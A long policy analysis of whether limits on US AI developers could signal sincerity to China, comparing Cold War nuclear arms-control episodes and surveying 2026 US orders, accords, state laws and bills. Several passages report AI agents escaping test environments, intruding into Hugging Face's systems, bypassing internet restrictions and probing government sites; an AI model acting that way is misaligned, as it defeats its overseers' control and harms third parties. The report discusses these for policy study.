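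In the meantime, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, had agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986 to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country to monitor testing. By mid-July the Americans had installed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost to the organisation at $2.4 million. The permanent stations would have instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep that could detect explosions on the site equivalent to a few tons of TNT, far below the treaty limit at the time of 150,000 tons.

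Soviet leaders wanted publicity from the project. In *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986), since declassified, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the stations on 9 July and told its propaganda department to promote them with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from a station. So the American analysts had good reason to see a publicity campaign. But the access was also real, and the Soviet government would have had trouble getting the publicity without it.

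The American government was slower to reciprocate. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring method. NRDC saw this as an attempt to force the administration's testing agenda on the Soviet side.

Some Americans did change their minds. Moderate House members took the stations as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. In August 1986 the House voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC credited its project with the vote, though it had an interest in doing so. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn. Reagan was more open to Gorbachev than many of his officials were. According to the National Security Archive (2016), some of them dismissed Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal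 to abolish nuclear weapons as "largely propaganda", but Reagan welcomed it, and his support helped bring about the Reykjavik summit that October.

The moratorium failed to stop American testing. After an American test in early February 1987, Gorbachev said he was no longer bound by the moratorium. When the Soviet Union prepared to test again, its officials told the American monitors to keep their equipment off for at least three days, according to *Soviets to resume N-testing*, a news report from that month in the Papers Past newspaper archive. The monitors could therefore record that the site was quiet, but Soviet officials could stop them from measuring a nuclear explosion.

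The project outlasted the moratorium. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the site to find out how sensitive the stations were. The following year each government measured a nuclear test at the other's site. Both countries had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which set the limit of 150,000 tons, in 1974. Doubts about Soviet compliance held up American ratification, and the treaty did not enter into force until the end of 1990.

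Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), credit the scientists with unblocking the talks by showing that seismic monitoring worked and that allegations of Soviet violations were mistaken. The claim about violations may go too far, because the Nuclear Threat Initiative still describes a Soviet test in August 1978 as having an apparent yield of more than 200,000 tons, and stations built eight years later at a different site could not settle what happened in that test.

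The NRDC project is the closest parallel to letting foreign evaluators test AI models. Its instruments measured explosions from outside, so the Americans learned nothing about how Soviet warheads worked. An evaluator can similarly test a model without receiving its weights. But as the three days of silence in 1987 suggest, the host in any such arrangement could withdraw access just when it had something to hide.

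### Matching cuts in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and, in normal circumstances, stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) on ships and attack submarines. The wording allowed the United States to put them back on ships in a crisis, as the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* points out.

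Gorbachev replied eight days later, promising to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to move the tactical weapons on ships and submarines into central storage. Declassified transcripts of his calls with Bush show that the Soviet cuts matched the American ones and sometimes exceeded them, according to the History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts*. The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that carrying out the pledges would destroy almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads. CIA analysts doubted Gorbachev's ability to do this more than his intentions, and expected him to ask for American help.

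Bush gave up little, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved that July, leaving few targets for short-range weapons in Europe. Gorbachev had survived a coup attempt in August and led a state that was falling apart, with thousands of small warheads spread across it. His officials also worked out how much money the cuts would save. Both leaders probably already wanted to get rid of these weapons, and Bush's announcement let Gorbachev do so without appearing to give in.

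In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, Sokov and Potter recommend the initiatives as a model for times when formal treaties are out of reach, because a president can make such cuts without the legislature's approval. But a later president can reverse them just as easily. The pledges also did not provide for inspections, and American officials later questioned whether Russia had kept all of its promises.

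### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). These devices stop people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States revealed some technical knowledge but reduced its own risk of suffering an unauthorised Soviet launch.

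This was a sensible policy but a weak signal, because even a government deeply hostile to the Soviet Union would want to stop a rogue Soviet officer from starting a nuclear war. For the same reason, Soviet officials could see the value of a lock without trusting American motives, and their engineers could judge the design themselves.

American officials were more reluctant to share the technology with Pakistan. They feared better locks would encourage its military to keep nuclear weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). RAND also argues that earlier contact between experts made cooperation with the Soviet Union possible, and that the lack of such contact held back cooperation with Pakistan and China, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

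American and Chinese weapons scientists had some contact. The Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory hosted a Chinese delegation in July 1978. In January 1979 its director, Harold Agnew, had dinner in Washington with the physicist Wang Ganchang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb. Agnew gave a talk at Fudan University in 1980, after leaving the laboratory, and agreed to return to China only if he could see its nuclear test site at Lop Nur. On that later trip he became the first Westerner to visit the site, where he walked through the tunnels and collected rock samples to take home. But by Hecker's account, these contacts grew out of basic science and personal friendships. They may have built some trust without giving either government an established way to discuss controlling warheads.

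In a study of American nuclear safety assistance that Hatz reviews, Ding found that sharing complex safety technologies requires much more trust than sharing simple ones, because each side has to reveal sensitive details to make them work. Much of AI safety is complex in this way, and some of it also makes models more useful. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly but can also make it follow Communist Party ideology.

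RAND therefore suggests that the United States stick to safer subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. This would limit what China might learn about American technology, but it would also give China less evidence of American intentions, because even a government seeking containment would readily share a reporting form. Such a government would be much less willing to share a safety method that also improved Chinese models.

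### Why some attempts worked better

The size of a sacrifice does little to explain how the other side responded. Nixon gave up a whole class of weapons, but the Soviet government cheated on the treaty that followed. Bush received a generous Soviet reply within eight days of announcing that he would give up weapons he hardly needed.

The other side's own interests better explain whether it reciprocated. In 1991 Gorbachev had his own reasons to cut nuclear weapons. In 1985 Reagan's officials wanted to keep testing, so matching even a believable Soviet moratorium would have meant doing something they thought harmful. A government that already wants to cooperate needs less proof of the other's sincerity. This suggests that American concessions on AI would work best where Chinese leaders have fears of their own, such as losing control of a model.

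The other side also has to be able to see the sacrifice. Foreign seismologists could detect whether the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons, but nobody outside the United States could confirm that it had no secret biological weapons. Outside checks seem to have mattered less for getting a first response than for making it last. The 1991 nuclear cuts began without inspections, and the lack of them caused trouble later.

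Repeating his offer helped Gorbachev, partly because he kept adding to it. He first stopped testing, then offered inspections, then admitted American scientists, and each step made it a little harder to argue that he only wanted publicity. Persuading Washington still took years, and his wider reforms probably convinced more people there than the seismic monitoring did.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

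Governments can count nuclear weapons, at least roughly, and can detect nuclear explosions because they shake the ground. AI models are files that a developer can copy and hide, and a secret training run may look much like ordinary work in a data centre. Verifying limits on AI training is therefore more like verifying the ban on biological weapons than verifying limits on nuclear tests, although very large data centres are harder to conceal than a laboratory.

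Bush could order the armed forces to withdraw their warheads. Private companies develop the leading American models, so a president would usually need a law, or the companies' consent, to impose a comparable limit. The companies would also lose money, whereas the Soviet government expected to save money by cutting its tactical weapons. A binding limit on American AI developers would therefore be harder to get but more convincing, because a government that only wanted to stay ahead would have more to lose by accepting it.

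Hatz argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to learn that an old policy wouldn't work for AI. Boudreaux and colleagues think the non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers could devastate each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that major powers will agree on AI until they share a similar understanding of what would keep them all safe.

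The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how fast the technology changes. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force, but its limit of 150 kilotons on nuclear tests still restricted tests in the same way by then. A limit on AI models that took even two years to negotiate might apply to models that no leading developer was still training.

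## Limits on US developers that exist or are before Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal statute sets safety rules specifically for American frontier developers. California and New York have their own laws, and the Trump administration relies on voluntary arrangements that are partly classified. Congress has not passed any of the much stricter rules its members have proposed, which include a licence requirement for releasing advanced models and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

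### The order and memorandum of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns cybersecurity, but one section sets up a way for the government to examine powerful models before release. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the arrangement.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

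All of this is legally voluntary. Before the order, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* describes the final text as explicitly forbidding that approach. The clause is a little narrower than that. It bars reading this section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing, so Congress could still create a licence by statute.

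In *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison of the main proposals in Congress, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This suggests that developers now wait for the government's agreement before release, although no law requires them to.

The order is public, but the benchmark is classified, and the order does not require the government to publish the threshold, the list of covered models or the test results. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting high-stakes AI on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence.

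The arrangement is also narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to evade its operators' control, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. And because the 30 days run up to a planned release, they would not apply to a model that a company kept for its own use.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). In it he replaced President Biden's framework and promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He told agencies to give national security staff access to the most advanced models without delay. He also ordered, within 90 to 120 days, an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, common methods for testing AI used in national security, and a classified annex.

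These instructions bind agencies and their suppliers but do not restrict what a company may train or sell to the public. The main demand on developers is that they must not be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. So a developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model the military was using would apparently need the government's approval before switching the model off.

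The memorandum instructs agencies to help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's answers. It doesn't name China, but The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* presents the instruction as protection against Chinese copying, which is probably what officials had in mind.

### The September accord and its deadlines

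On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord's text says it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

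Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October the White House announced a task force called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

The accord had no dates, but in early December the SI Force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee.

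The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

The government has its own evaluators at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The three strictest regulatory bills in Congress would also put their regulator in the Commerce Department.

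### California and New York

The binding rules come from the states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Before he signed it, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that his signature would make California the first state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI.

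California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let the state block a model, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

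New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the SI Force's deadline for hiring auditors.

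The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), but that law deals with discrimination by algorithms. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress has not overridden California's law or New York's.

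In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, suspending them for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Six months later, none of the three most serious bills would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

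### The incident behind the July bills

An OpenAI agent's escape into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 changed the debate in Congress. The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, to break out of its test environment. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

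A rule that applied only at public release would have come too late, because one of the models was an unreleased prototype. Legislators reacted quickly, introducing two bills that summer. On 21 July Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up testing before deployment. The following month Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed a bill to monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. Whitesides' office noted in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the largest companies' most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees.

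### Three bills for a federal regulator

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, describes it as the part of their June draft that dealt with oversight of frontier developers. Its requirements would scale with the developer's size. They include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill was also meant to replace a patchwork of state rules.

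Trahan has since revised the bill, dropping the preemption of stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues compare it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department establish evaluations for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

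The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. Schiff, a Democrat, introduced MONITOR on 3 December. It also relies on such organisations, but it would create a full licensing system in which developers would need approval to release an advanced model.

SAFE goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before deployment, whether to customers or to the companies' own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

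SAFE is also the first bill to address the speed of AI development directly. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues argue that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. Limits on inputs could presumably cover computing power. That would make SAFE the closest of the three bills to a cap on training, though the centre would have to decide whether to impose one.

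Most of SAFE would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost at once. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December.

### A Senate draft, a ban and a company's bill

In September a bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a separate bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. Four days later Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. The draft would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

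This appears to be the bill that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was discussing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By 9 October a deal seemed distant, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that goes much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

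Anthropic, meanwhile, had been circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic then called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

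The table compares the six proposals. A dash marks a point that the accounts cited above leave open.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Can the government block a model? | Models used only inside the company | Stronger state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Yes, release needs approval | — | Remain | Introduced in the Senate, 3 December |
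| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Yes, including by emergency order | Covered | Remain | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developer's size (in the July version) | Yes | — | Remain | Revised by Trahan, without Obernolte |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care on AI companies | Yes | — | Overridden | No deal by October |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence | Yes, by a permanent ban | — | — | Unveiled 23 September |
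| Anthropic's draft | — | Only through a court, for imminent catastrophic risk | — | Some overridden | Leaked; Anthropic promised changes |

Penalties and military use are harder to compare. SAFE's sponsors promise civil penalties in addition to the liability rules. Hashim and colleagues give no penalties for MONITOR or FRONTIER and mention no limits on government or military use in any of the three bills. The published case for these bills concerns what companies do with their models, while NSPM-11 governs military use.

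### How the sponsors argue, and who mentions China

The sponsors justify the outline mainly on domestic safety grounds. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, wanted companies to show that they had done their homework and wanted Utah to have room to set its own safeguards. Beyer came closest to an international argument, calling the outline a roadmap to a safer future "for the country and the world", but none of the three mentioned China.

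Schiff made a similar case in September. He warned about developers losing control of AI agents and compared the current situation to Congress's failure to regulate social media. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

The statements on the original FRONTIER Act refer to rivalry more often, though they do not name China. Obernolte said his bill would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI". Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, said in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Warner likewise presented his wider set of AI bills as a way for the country to lead the world in developing AI responsibly (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls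 Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026).

In July, Schiff also proposed a bill with the Republican senator Jim Banks that would let AI companies share information about distillation attacks by "foreign adversaries" (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The bill would protect American developers from copying but would not limit what they build.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms and take over in January. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill in the last weeks of the session, but there is little sign that one is close to passing. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

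The new majority will choose the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get hearings and votes. Maria Cantwell, now the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. In October she set out six principles for governing frontier AI, which the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a response to catastrophic risks and other harms. Brett Guthrie will lose the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He is not an obvious opponent of regulation, since he said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

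Democrats still can't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump's accord left open turning audits and internal controls into law, so a bill limited to those steps would probably pass more easily than one that required licences or imposed a ban.

Under SAFE's present timetable, even if Trump signed it in July 2027, most of its requirements would not take effect until January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

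## When a limit on US developers would tell China something, and what it would cost

Passing one of these bills could reassure China, though nobody in Congress wrote them for that purpose. A government that only wanted to hold China back would have little reason to slow its own companies.

Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked for something like this. One of its published conditions for discussing AI rules was that the United States "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies", for instance through investigations and third-party audits (quoted in translation in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The Center, a left-leaning Washington think tank, thinks the US has mostly met this condition, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires independent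 audits. That seems generous, since the Illinois audits begin only in January 2028 and the federal testing arrangement is largely secret.

Trump told reporters in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. If a president with these views accepted a real limit, China would learn more from it than from the same step by someone who had always wanted one.

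### A freeze and a ceiling

Some limits would protect the American lead. Suppose American developers are three months ahead and both countries progress at the same speed. If both stop today, the Americans stay three months ahead for as long as the freeze lasts, so a government seeking containment might gladly agree to the freeze.

If both countries accepted a ceiling on model capability that American developers would reach in one month and Chinese developers in four, the Americans would have to stop first and the Chinese could catch up. A ceiling just above the present frontier would therefore eliminate the American lead, so a government trying to contain China would have good reason to refuse it.

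A freeze on American developers alone would be even more convincing, but Chinese developers would catch up in three months and then move ahead.

A ceiling on models would still leave the US with an advantage in computing power. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. If both countries had equally capable models, computers in the US could run roughly seven times as many copies as computers in China. Chinese officials could reasonably complain that the ceiling moves the competition to chips, where American export controls hold China back.

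### Company and government use

A limit that applied only to public release could even help contain China. Chinese companies would lose access to the strongest American models, and Chinese developers would have fewer outputs from American models to train on. American developers and the US government could keep using the strongest models.

The Trump administration has already applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress. This presumably cost Anthropic sales, but China could not tell whether officials were worried about the models themselves or about who might get them.

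An exemption for military use would be a larger gap. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. The Pentagon has since made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a law restricted what these companies sold to the public but not what they supplied to the armed forces, Chinese officials could conclude that the US was keeping its best models for military use.

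How much an exemption matters depends on the complaint. President Johnson's 1967 offer of nuclear inspections left out weapons plants, but it still addressed the objection that the rules would handicap foreign industry. An AI law with a military exemption could similarly address CCTV's complaint about American companies, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese general worried about the Pentagon.

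### Domestic motives and waiting for China

A law may also give China little evidence of US motives because its supporters had other reasons to pass it. Suppose that after the Hugging Face incident, a US government sincere about AI risk would pass a safety law with probability 0.5, and one trying to contain China would pass it with probability 0.4, because voters demand it from both. If China initially puts the probability that the US is sincere at 0.2, the law should raise that only to about 0.24.

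Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, regardless of what the other does. He argues against treating safety measures as concessions, because a half-hearted concession to a foreign government won't produce real safety. This is a good reason to begin with rules that Americans want for themselves. China benefits from safer American models whatever the motive, and a law with support at home is more likely to last. Congress could then add provisions that are hard to explain by domestic politics, such as letting Chinese experts see audit results. China would learn more about US intentions from those provisions than from the rest of the law.

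A limit also has to begin without waiting for China. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. If officials in both countries reason this way, neither country will start.

OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It has since been revising its framework. A law with such a clause could lapse quickly, because Chinese open models already have some dangerous abilities. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

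American developers already face more federal checks in the US than their Chinese competitors do, because the White House exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary testing arrangement. It did so after American technology companies resisted action against those models. This is a poor signal to China, because the arrangement is secret and the exemption had an obvious domestic cause.

Finally, China needs a way to check whether the US is keeping to a limit. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the US. A limit on known models would be easier to check but would not rule out secret ones.

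The main American limits and proposals have few of the features that would convince China. All four in this table could operate without waiting for China.

| Limit | Would it slow the leading developers? | Does it cover government use? | Can outsiders check it? | Is it hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing under the June 2026 order | By up to about 30 days a model | No | No, the benchmark is classified | No |
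| September 2026 accord | Probably very little | No | Partly, through auditors the companies hire | No |
| California's SB 53 | Probably very little | Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity | Partly, through published safety frameworks | Fairly hard for a president |
| SAFE Act, if passed | Yes, if the regulator used its powers | Its sponsors mention no such limits | Unclear | Yes |

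### How large the American lead is

How much the US would give up by limiting its developers depends on the size of its lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common scale that combines several tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

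Epoch AI has found that the lag on its index of general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a wider gap in hacking, where GLM-5.3 scored about as well in October as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The choice of test can matter even more than the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a much larger gap on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train towards questions they have seen.

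| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

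The lead can also look much smaller. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro online from 23 October, 12 days before its weights were due. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model then scored 55 on another combined index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

None of these measures includes unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and this could be true in both countries. The figures also compare open models with closed ones, so they would leave out a stronger Chinese model that its developer kept closed. Three months is a reasonable working figure for the American lead in released models, but the lead could be longer or shorter once unreleased models are counted.

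### What OpenAI's pause cost

OpenAI's pause last autumn gives a rough idea of the cost of stopping. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the internet restrictions in its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

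If each day of the pause delayed OpenAI by a day and didn't delay its rivals, the pause used up 11 days of a 93-day lead, or about 12%. The same 11 days are 9% of Epoch AI's four-month average and about 6% of the lead in hacking.

The US as a whole probably lost less, because OpenAI's decision did not bind Anthropic, which had the best public model in December.

OpenAI itself probably lost more than 11 days. It decided to begin a new training run rather than restart the one in which the escape happened, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training", 北京商报, 2026). In late September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

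OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier two-week pause that summer in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 27% of a 93-day lead.

China could learn little about the US government's intentions from the September pause, because a company made the decision for its own reasons. OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" if a model reaches a critical level of risk before suitable safeguards exist, but Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out that the framework is voluntary. The Chinese newspaper report treated the pause as a warning about AI agents escaping control, not as a gesture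 towards China.

The pause was also hard to observe. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, five days after the escape, and did not say until 23 October that training had resumed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Its products kept working throughout, so customers could not tell that training had stopped. If a government had ordered the pause to reassure China, Chinese officials would have had to take the company's word for when it began and ended.

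### Slower progress, compliance and lost sales

Delaying releases would reduce the American lead less over time than slowing development. If every American model had to wait 30 days before release, the public frontier would fall back by 30 days, about a third of the 93-day lead. That loss would not grow with each new model as long as training continued. A rule that slowed American progress by 10% would shrink the lead by about 36 days each year and eliminate it in two and a half years. At 20% slower, the lead would last about 15 months.

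These figures assume that Chinese developers keep up their present speed. American officials accuse them of training on the answers of American models. If that is an important part of their progress, slower American releases would slow them too. But Patell and Guest note that a small lead in AI might grow into a much larger one. In that case, even a short delay could lose the US a much larger future lead, and a government that cared mainly about its lead would be especially reluctant to accept the delay.

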